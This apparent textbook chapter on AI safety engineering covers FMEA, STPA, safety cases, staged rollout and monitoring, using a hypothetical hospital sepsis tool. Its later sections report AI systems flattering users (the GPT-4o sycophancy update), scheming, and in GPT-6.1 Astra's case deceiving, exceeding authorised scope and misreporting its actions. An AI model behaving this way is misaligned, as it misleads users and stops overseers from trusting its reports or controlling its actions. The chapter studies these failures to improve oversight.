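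The arithmetic is less reliable than the list. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. A product of 72 can come from 24 different combinations of scores. For example, the repaired phone link (9 × 4 × 2) gets the same result as a display glitch that happens every few days, takes a while to spot and hurts hardly anyone (2 × 9 × 4). A team can at least avoid confusing the two by looking at severity separately.

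A more serious weakness is that nothing on the form prompts the team to question a rule that works as specified. In the case of the 82-year-old woman whose second warning came seven hours late, the form would have a line for the filter that holds back repeat warnings for twelve hours. The filter could fail by letting a repeat through, or by holding one back for thirteen hours. It worked as specified that night, so the team would have had no failure to score, though somebody might still have objected to the rule.

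The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects accidents of this type. On the Mars Polar Lander, software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. FMEA can also waste effort on breakdowns that harm nobody. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, list the method under "unreliable but not unsafe".

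### Working back from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Leveson and Thomas developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller is anyone or anything that makes decisions to keep a process within limits, such as a doctor, a program or a hospital board.

Analysts begin with the losses that the people affected want to avoid. For the sepsis tool, these might be death or lasting injury from late treatment (L1), injury from treatment that a patient did not need (L2), and harm to other patients whose nurse is busy answering warnings (L3). They then write down the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten at most, and describing the state of the whole system each time. "The phone's battery is flat" is a cause, and it comes later. The hospital might write:

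- H1: A patient with sepsis goes more than an hour without an examination. (L1)
- H2: A patient without sepsis receives antibiotics. (L2)
- H3: A ward has too few nurses free for its other patients. (L3)

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. H1 implies that staff must examine any patient within an hour of the patient developing sepsis. If they don't, a back-up constraint requires somebody to discover the delay and start treatment.

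The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In words, the hospital's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Medical director | Approves wards, threshold and warning rules; can switch the tool off | Monthly count of warnings |
| Sepsis software | Sends warnings that oblige a nurse to visit within thirty minutes | Readings and blood results in the patient's record |
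| Nurse | Examines the patient; calls a doctor | What the nurse sees at the bedside |
| Doctor | Orders tests; prescribes treatment | The nurse's account; test results |

An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can give an instruction. Later steps examine whether anyone follows it. The diagram already shows that no feedback runs from the nurse to the software, so when the nurse found at six in the evening that the woman was in pain, the software received nothing. The medical director gets little more feedback, only a count of warnings sent and no count of patients missed.

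In the third step, analysts go through each control action and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. For the action "send a warning", they could be:

- Not given when needed: the software sends no warning when a patient's score has jumped since the last examination. (H1)
- Given when it causes harm: the software sends a warning about a patient whom a doctor is already treating for sepsis, while the ward is short of nurses. (H3)
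- Given too early, too late or in the wrong order: the software sends the warning five minutes before the shift changes, to a nurse who is about to go home. (H1)
- Stopped too soon or continued too long: the warning disappears from the phone once the nurse opens it, before anyone has reached the patient. (H1)

The circumstances matter because a warning is harmless in itself and the hospital wants most warnings. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete. Even if they are, the proof doesn't cover the circumstances, which somebody has to think of. An engineer who has never worked on a ward could easily overlook the change of shift.

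The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Beginners tend to get stuck on these explanations, which are called loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly for that reason and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. A common cause is an error in the process model, which is the controller's picture of what it controls. For twelve hours after the first warning, the software in effect treats the woman as dealt with, and it receives no feedback that would correct this. Analysts must also consider cases where nobody carries out a good instruction. The software might send the second warning correctly while the night nurse is in an isolation room, in gown and gloves, with the phone outside.

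From the scenarios the hospital can derive safety requirements:

- The software must send a new warning, whatever the time since the last one, if the score has risen by 10 points since a nurse last examined the patient.
- The nurse must record the result of each visit on the phone, and the software must use it.
- If nobody accepts a warning within ten minutes, the software must send it to the nurse in charge.

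Under the first requirement, the woman's rise from 63 to 78 would have brought a nurse to her at eleven at night. But the requirement would also produce more warnings on every ward, and so more of H3. The hospital therefore has to analyse its own remedies in the same way, using past records to count how many extra warnings they would cause.

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, in which an unsafe action stays on the list even if there is a safeguard elsewhere. The twelve-hour filter would stay on the list even if a rule required nurses to visit every four hours. This is a sensible way to search for problems, but it doesn't show where a hospital with forty of them and a small budget should begin. Ranking them by the losses they lead to helps a little. An organisation that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk still needs an estimate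 of how often each hazard occurs, which neither STPA nor the scores in FMEA can supply.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method, and the comparisons they cite come from MIT workshops on it, so independent results would be stronger evidence. The claim about cost is especially doubtful, because *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which is favourable to STPA, describes cost as the main limit on its use.

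### Trying it on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how well STPA transfers to AI. They analysed three systems: a Dutch tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to let an algorithm set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. Rismani carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis tool, she drew on a published paper and conversations with two of the developers. For the insulin project, she met two researchers regularly over eight months, and for the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen. The researchers used this work to develop guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they revised after trying them with graduate students.

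The Dutch tool was running in the background, without influencing care. Rismani and colleagues divided its life into data collection, model development and clinical use, and listed nine unsafe control actions in data collection and twelve in each of the other two stages. An easily missed hazard in the data is that hospital records contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, perhaps an urgent blood test. A model trained on that information could score very well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but be of little use before anyone suspects sepsis.

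The four steps needed only moderate changes. PHASE widens the list of losses to include privacy and, for the artists, creativity. It also lets the same component take different positions in the diagram. The Dutch tool's alarms are feedback to the doctor if doctors may ignore them, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow them, the tool becomes a controller above the doctor. Rismani and colleagues drew a separate diagram for that second case. The invented hospital, perhaps without noticing, has made the same choice for its nurses by requiring a visit within thirty minutes. The guidelines also add loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than its safeguards are adapted.

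The study shows that people can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. It provides less evidence that using STPA makes those systems safer, because nobody measured harm before and after the analysis, or had a second analyst repeat it to see whether they would find the same hazards.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis takes time and expertise, and that the analyst needs a view of the whole system, including how the developers work. They chose their cases partly because they could get that access, which a hospital buying a finished product may not have. Incentives are another obstacle. In the image-generator case, one loss scenario involved a reviewer with too little time to check the training data before launch. A company that leaves its reviewers so little time is unlikely to pay for a full STPA. The guidelines do limit a first attempt to three or four controllers and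 four or five control actions.

### Language models and agents

Engineers have since applied STPA to language models and used language models to carry it out. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that models draft the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, the most laborious steps, for human engineers to work from. This could reduce the work involved. But the drafting tool then affects safety too, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, the gate through which results leave the tool, and the engineer on call.

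Two other works use STPA to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) traces many loss scenarios to process models that are wrong or incomplete. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that actions with the wrong timing or duration may be particularly hard to deal with, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent rebook scans and puts a nurse formally in control, able to reverse any change. If the agent makes forty changes in a minute, several patients may miss a scan before the nurse has read the list.

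### The nurse as a safeguard

Most plans for using AI in hospitals include a person who checks its output. That person is a control like any other, and can fail in the four ways already listed. A nurse who receives an AI warning might not go to the bedside, might go but wrongly dismiss the warning, might arrive too late, or might stop observing the patient too soon.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates one of her ironies, that designers bring in an automatic system because it does the job more reliably than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. People are bad at this. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes her on experiments in which even highly motivated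 people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Operators also get less practice at the task itself, and when they have to take over quickly they know little about what has been going on.

Nurses don't spend whole shifts watching for an alert as control room operators might, but the comparison still explains why the tool's two kinds of error are so different. A nurse who gets a false alarm is already at the bedside and can see that the patient looks well. If the tool misses a case, the nurse has to suspect sepsis without any prompt. The model often misses sepsis in the hospital's very old patients, so they depend on nurses recognising it unprompted, a skill that nurses have fewer reasons to practise when they use the tool.

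Dobbe sets out four conditions for control. A controller must have a goal, be able to act, be able to observe the process, and have a model of how it works (including, for a human controller, how the AI behaves). To meet these conditions, the nurse needs time, information and authority.

Time is the easiest to check. At ten minutes a visit, three warnings at once fill the half hour the hospital allows, leaving no time for other patients. A score of 78 alone gives the nurse very little information. The phone should also show which readings changed, how old the blood results are and when somebody last examined the patient. Nurses need to know that the tool is weak on patients without a fever and that the lack of a warning may mean that one was suppressed. Authority means that a nurse who is worried about a patient with a score of 35 can call a doctor at three in the morning, and the doctor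 will come. It also means that the nurse may leave a warning unanswered for a few minutes to help someone who is choking. If the hospital disciplines nurses for late responses but never for missing sepsis when there was no warning, it teaches them to follow the phone.

The hospital can test whether nurses catch the sepsis cases the tool misses before relying on them to do so. In a training room, it could give nurses a series of simulated patients, including some with sepsis but no warning from the tool, and see how many of those cases they catch during a busy hour. If they catch few, the hospital should not count nurses as protection against the tool's misses, whatever the user manual says about clinical judgement.

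Without such a check, the human may serve mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in automated systems and their media coverage. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. A newspaper column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to people including the operators at Three Mile Island and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash. At the invented hospital, a report on the 82-year-old woman could accurately state that the night nurse did not examine her, but the twelve-hour rule would then stay in place for the next patient.

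Operators sometimes make mistakes that deserve criticism, and the idea of a crumple zone should not excuse all of them. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. Federal investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers. They also found that Tesla's design let drivers disengage for long periods and that the automated system could not identify a truck crossing its path, both of which a carmaker can address before another crash.

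### What the team does not think of

Every method described so far depends on the people who use it. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams in England that used FMEA on two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The organisers had invited 70 people, and 14 took part. An observer on the wards confirmed that the teams had described the main steps of the process correctly. But the teams had foreseen the type of only 13 of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. A senior doctor who later read the results noticed that the teams had also left out checking for allergies. Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and staff do not report everything, but these limitations do not easily account for the gap.

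Other evidence is consistent with this. According to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, published FMEAs of radiosurgery, a precise form of radiotherapy, list between 86 and 409 failures. Differences in equipment and scope must explain some of this range, but probably not all of it. STPA has the same weakness. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the Dutch sepsis tool in clinical use, they left nurses and parents out of the diagram for simplicity, although a nurse may well be the first to see that a baby is ill. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

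The hospital's notes assistant could receive any question, so "a nurse uses the assistant" is too vague to analyse. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with image generators, and dealt with it by analysing one specific use, in which someone makes a storyboard and publishes the video. The hospital could likewise analyse what happens when a nurse asks for a drug dose at night. Choosing one use makes the analysis possible, but it leaves out the uses that nobody has selected. For example, a ward clerk might be using the assistant a month later to decide which patients to move.

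Adversarial testing, or red teaming, finds some of the failures that analysts have missed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent under disturbances chosen to cause trouble instead of random ones, which exposed failures that would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to appear. For the sepsis tool, testers could search for the smallest change to a sick patient's record that brings the score below 60, such as one missing temperature reading. They could give the notes assistant contradictory notes, or ask it about a dose in five misleading ways. The results do not show how often a failure will occur on the ward. Testers also need to include the phones, the warning rules and the night shift, not only the model.

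Past incidents take less effort to use. The two antibiotic teams could have found the omitted doses in their own hospitals' records, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams need more information than their members' experience provides. Public databases of AI incidents add cases from elsewhere. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents in one of these databases and found malicious intent in only eight, which suggests that a team should not spend most of its time imagining attackers. Records help least with new systems, which have hardly any. The sepsis tool has no history on the cancer ward, so the hospital would learn more by inviting one of the ward's nurses, who knows which drugs suppress a fever.

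## How is the decision to release or change a system justified?

The hospital now has a list of hazards for its new cancer ward, but the medical director still has to decide whether to switch the sepsis tool on there. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues explain in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that in fields such as nuclear power, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to run the system. The designer of an American reactor, for example, has to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. By the same rule, the tool stays off in the cancer ward until somebody makes a case for using it.

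### A safety case for the cancer ward

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw them as diagrams, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one widely used notation.

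*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about something, such as "nurses reach the patient within thirty minutes". Evidence is material that establishes a fact, such as a month of phone logs. The argument is the reasoning that explains why those logs are grounds for believing the claim. People tend to leave the argument out. For example, Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI that supports a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with test results but no reasoning to connect the two.

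The hospital's top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for adults on the cancer ward. By "acceptably safe" it means that patients with sepsis, in every age group, get treatment in time at least as often as they would without the tool. A first draft of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital has found the main hazards on this ward | It used two methods that find different problems, with a ward nurse on the team | Records of both analyses |
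| 2. The tool warns of at least 80 per cent of sepsis cases | It did so for past patients, and this ward's patients are similar | The supplier's test on stored records |
| 3. A nurse reaches the patient within thirty minutes of a warning | The ward has as many nurses per warning as the general wards | Phone logs from the general wards; staffing plan |
| 4. Nurses find most of the cases that the tool misses | They check every patient every four hours, whatever the score | Results of a training-room exercise |
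| 5. The hospital will notice if sub-claims 2 to 4 stop being true | It measures each of them every month | Monitoring plan |

The team also writes down two assumptions that it does not try to prove: that blood results come back within two hours, and that the supplier does not change the model.

Sub-claim 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Its evidence is sound, because the tool did catch 80 per cent of the cases in the stored records. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim like this from the useful claim that people want to derive from it, which here is that the tool will catch 80 per cent of cases on the cancer ward. Deriving the second claim from the first depends on the assumption that "this ward's patients are similar". The drugs that suppress fever make this doubtful, because the tool already does badly with very old patients, who often have no fever either.

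Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt like this a defeater. They want the team to write it into the case, attached to the claim it concerns, and either refute it with further evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay on file so a later reviewer with the same worry can see that somebody has dealt with it.

They also ask whether the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim were true. In the draft it could, because the tool might send its warning and the nurse might arrive in ten minutes while the only doctor on duty is busy with a cardiac arrest. The case therefore needs a sixth sub-claim, about how soon a doctor prescribes treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby's full standard is that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the conclusion. A case for a hospital ward will probably never meet that standard, but trying to meet it is a good way to find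 omissions like this one.

Some risk will remain, and Feakins and colleagues explain that a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, used a training method to reduce scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own aims. The method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the developer may choose to accept the remaining risk.

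### Going live in stages

A release gate is a point at which a system, or a change to one, needs approval against set criteria before it goes live. An organisation can use several gates in a row and expose more people after each one. (Who has the power to refuse is a question for the discussion of responsibility.) For the cancer ward, the stages might be:

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the hospital learns | When it stops |
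|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, twelve weeks | Nobody, as nurses work as before | How many cases the tool would catch, and how many warnings it would send | It catches fewer than 80 per cent of cases |
| One bay of eight beds, six weeks | The patients in that bay | Whether nurses arrive in time, and what they leave undone to do so | More than one warning in ten goes unanswered for thirty minutes |
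| The whole ward | Every patient on it | Problems too rare to appear earlier | A patient suffers serious harm in which the tool may have played a part |

During silent running, the software calculates scores and records its warnings but does not alert staff by phone. This stage also shows how often staff on the new ward treat sepsis in time without the tool. The hospital needs this figure for its top claim and does not yet have it.

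Suppose 30 patients on the ward develop sepsis in those twelve weeks, and the tool would have given a warning for 18 of them, or 60 per cent. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 41 to 77 per cent. Even the top of that range is below 80 per cent, so sub-claim 2 fails and the tool does not go live.

The hospital could ask the supplier to retrain the model, which might take a year. It could instead add a guard, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for components that nobody fully understands. A guard is a simple, separate check that engineers can test much more thoroughly than the model. For example, the software could send a warning whenever a patient's systolic blood pressure falls below 90, whatever the score. If that rule had caught 7 of the 12 missed patients, the total caught would have risen to 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent.

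The result of 83 per cent only just passes. With 30 patients, it is compatible with a true rate as low as 65 per cent. The team also chose the rule after looking at these same patients, which biases the result upwards. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to judge both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Here, that confidence is weak. A further silent run with new patients would strengthen it but take three more months.

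The hospital should write down its stopping criteria before it sees any results, because people who have waited three months for a tool can easily persuade themselves that 76 per cent is close enough.

The hospital also needs to plan for rollback, which means returning a live system to an earlier version. On the cancer ward, the earlier version is a paper checklist. Nurses can go back to it only if the forms are still available and they remember how to use them, so the hospital should practise the switch once while the system is working normally.

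### Every change is a new release

A safety case covers one version of a system in one setting. Bloomfield and Rushby consider configuration management a minimum condition for trusting any system. It means recording exactly what is running, so that everyone knows which version the evidence refers to. After a change, some of that evidence may no longer apply.

A new version of the model puts sub-claim 2 in doubt, even if the supplier reports that it is better on average. Lowering the warning threshold from 60 to 50 doesn't change the model, but it puts sub-claim 3 in doubt because the nurses would have far more warnings to answer. Changing a prompt, the standing written instruction that a language model receives with every request, can matter as much as either of these changes. For example, a notes assistant told to keep its summaries under a hundred words may leave out a patient's penicillin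 allergy.

Repeating twelve weeks of silent running for each of these changes would be excessive. The team can identify the sub-claims a change could affect and retest them. For the threshold, it could count how many extra warnings the new setting would have produced on past records, then try it in one bay.

A supplier's update is harder to manage when the hospital does not hear about it. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice, so their owners cannot assume they are still running the system they assessed. The hospital's contract could require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available for three months. The hospital could also run the same 200 stored records through the sepsis tool every night. If any score differs from the night before, something has changed. This check is harder for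 the notes assistant, because a language model may word its answer differently each time, and someone would have to judge whether the content had become worse.

Updates can also fail on a very large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this case, and they count how a supplier distributes updates as a separate risk.

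Regulators face the same problem when manufacturers keep improving medical software. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

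For example, the maker of the sepsis tool might plan to retrain the model every six months on newer records from general wards. The plan would specify a set of test patients whose records are never used for training, and a pass mark of 80 per cent overall with no decline in any age group. The maker would not release a version that failed. The FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to extend the tool from adults to children or to let it order antibiotics. Those changes need a new application.

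The FDA approves a list of changes, and the tests they must pass, before the new versions exist. This is sensible if the tests measure whatever might go wrong. But the plan binds only the manufacturer. An update authorised in advance can still surprise hospital staff, and the FDA will not have checked whether nurses on a cancer ward have time to respond to the system's warnings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

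OpenAI had several of these checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It still had to withdraw the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

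According to the second account, OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Experienced staff also talked to each new model, in what the company called "vibe checks". Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

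OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and these impressions. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to evidence helps explain the mistake. They ask how much a result adds to belief in a claim and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. Users will probably like a model that has become more helpful, but they will probably also like one that has become more flattering, at least in a short trial. The good ratings were therefore weak evidence of which kind of model OpenAI had built. The testers' unease would have been surprising if the model had only become more helpful, so it deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

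The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions for the whole service) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The emergency prompt was also a new release, and it went out within hours. That was probably right in the circumstances, but an organisation should decide in advance which changes it may make at that speed.

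OpenAI then changed its rules so that behavioural problems, including deception, invented facts and personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is an expert's impression and user trials look good. Somebody must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch. The company also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. Reasoning that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", it promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

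A slower rollout might have limited the harm, because two days of monitoring would have been more useful before the update reached everyone. But a staged rollout helps only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of users for a month and judged it by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it might have become more confident in a harmful update.

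### Two releases held back in autumn 2026

In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. But deception contributed to its decision in September 2026 not to release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that day that the company had cancelled a launch planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

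Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. The second failing is a particular problem for a safety case because, if a model misreports what it has done, its reports can no longer serve as evidence for any other claim.

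The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up what people had expected to be a major improvement over the previous model, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Overstepping and misreporting would also be hardest to catch on those tasks.

A few days later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and now needs the backup layers and slow planning of a nuclear plant, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The Astra decision is evidence that the final check can stop a release, but it does not settle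 this dispute, because Robinson's complaint was about the care taken before a model reaches that check.

Anthropic, a rival developer, went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes stopping or pausing development itself as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic can therefore still use its models inside the company before any release.

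Two of Anthropic's other measures deal with that earlier period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic set a condition that it had to meet before the next model existed, whereas OpenAI stopped a finished model after testing it.

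### Are the arguments any good?

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have too few such early gates. They come from the older tradition of safety engineering, and they argue that AI laboratories and the researchers around them have borrowed the term "safety case" without the method. In their account, the laboratories argue that a model is safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it at release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step in the argument.

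They want a case to begin before development and continue until the system is retired. For an AI model, it would record early decisions, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. They also object to a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the more capable a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it.

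AI developers have a reasonable excuse for relying on tests, because they know much less about how their systems fail than aircraft engineers do. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the older quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. The GPT-4o update is a warning because each of its changes had looked beneficial alone, so a case built on those separate decisions would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion.

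But the same episode also supports the use of development records. Anyone who had asked at the design stage what a model might learn from thumbs-up ratings could have guessed that it would learn to please people. If the developers had recorded that question, the testers would have known to look for sycophancy. Development records can't replace tests of a large AI model, but they can help testers choose better tests.

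A second complaint, older than modern AI, is that a safety case can rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for over thirty years. Haddon-Cave condemned such work as "paper safety", the term Feakins and colleagues use for this kind of bureaucratic exercise.

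Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. That is a fair answer about good safety cases, but it is less reassuring about typical ones, because the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also worked in an industry that knew how to produce a proper one.

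Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, share this worry and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Someone who sets out to show that a tool is safe will notice evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret doubtful results favourably. Besides writing defeaters into the case, they suggest that the team start from the claim "the tool is unsafe on the cancer ward" and try to refute it. A separate group can also write a counter-case, since a team that lists its own doubts can pick the ones it knows how to answer. The hospital would do well to give that job to people who gain nothing from the launch, perhaps two night nurses from another ward with paid time to do it.

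They also warn that people often draw the boundary of the case too narrowly, around the algorithm, and leave out the people and the service around it, as the first draft for the cancer ward left out the doctor. Testing a model as a black box, with random inputs or attacks, gives very little confidence that it is safe enough for a critical use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that trying harder with everyday methods will not provide enough confidence, because critical systems need different methods. In the company and government frameworks they examined, the usual remedy for a fault was to adjust the model, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. A guard such as the blood-pressure rule is safer in this respect because it still works if the model's scores are wrong.

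A full safety case can run to hundreds of pages, which a nurse on a night shift will not read. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short statement for the people who use a system, explaining why they should trust it and under what conditions. On the cancer ward, a card could say that the tool misses about one in six cases of sepsis there, mostly in patients whose drugs hide a fever, so the lack of an alert does not mean that a patient is well.

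## How can operators tell whether a system is still safe?

The figure on the cancer ward's card, one missed case in six, comes from only 30 patients. By the following spring the ward may have new drugs, new nurses and a different laboratory. The card will still show the old figure, so somebody has to check whether it is still accurate.

### Indicators that belong to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires measures more specific than the counts most organisations already keep, such as how many warnings went out last month. It defines a safety performance indicator as a "metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim", a definition that Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) examine in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit,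 attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim has failed, and the team has to reopen that part of the case.

The hospital could use these three:

| Indicator | Claim in the safety case | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases in which the tool sent a warning | The tool warns of at least 80 per cent of cases | 80 per cent |
| Share of warnings that bring a nurse to the bedside within thirty minutes | A nurse reaches the patient within thirty minutes | 90 per cent |
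| Share of four-hourly checks that nurses do on time | Nurses find most of the cases that the tool misses | 95 per cent |

The share of cases with a warning is a lagging indicator, because by the time that share falls, patients have already gone without a warning. Late bedside checks are a leading indicator, because they can reveal a problem before it harms any patient. UL 4600 does not allow an organisation to rely on lagging indicators alone.

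Suppose that in February nurses reach only 84 per cent of patients within thirty minutes. Nobody has been harmed, but the hospital can no longer support one of the claims that justified using the tool on the ward. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the hospital can revise the safety case, restrict how people use the system, or change the system itself. For a fleet of cars, restrictions range from limiting speed to taking every vehicle off the road. The hospital might go back to the paper checklist at night until it has filled two vacant nursing posts.

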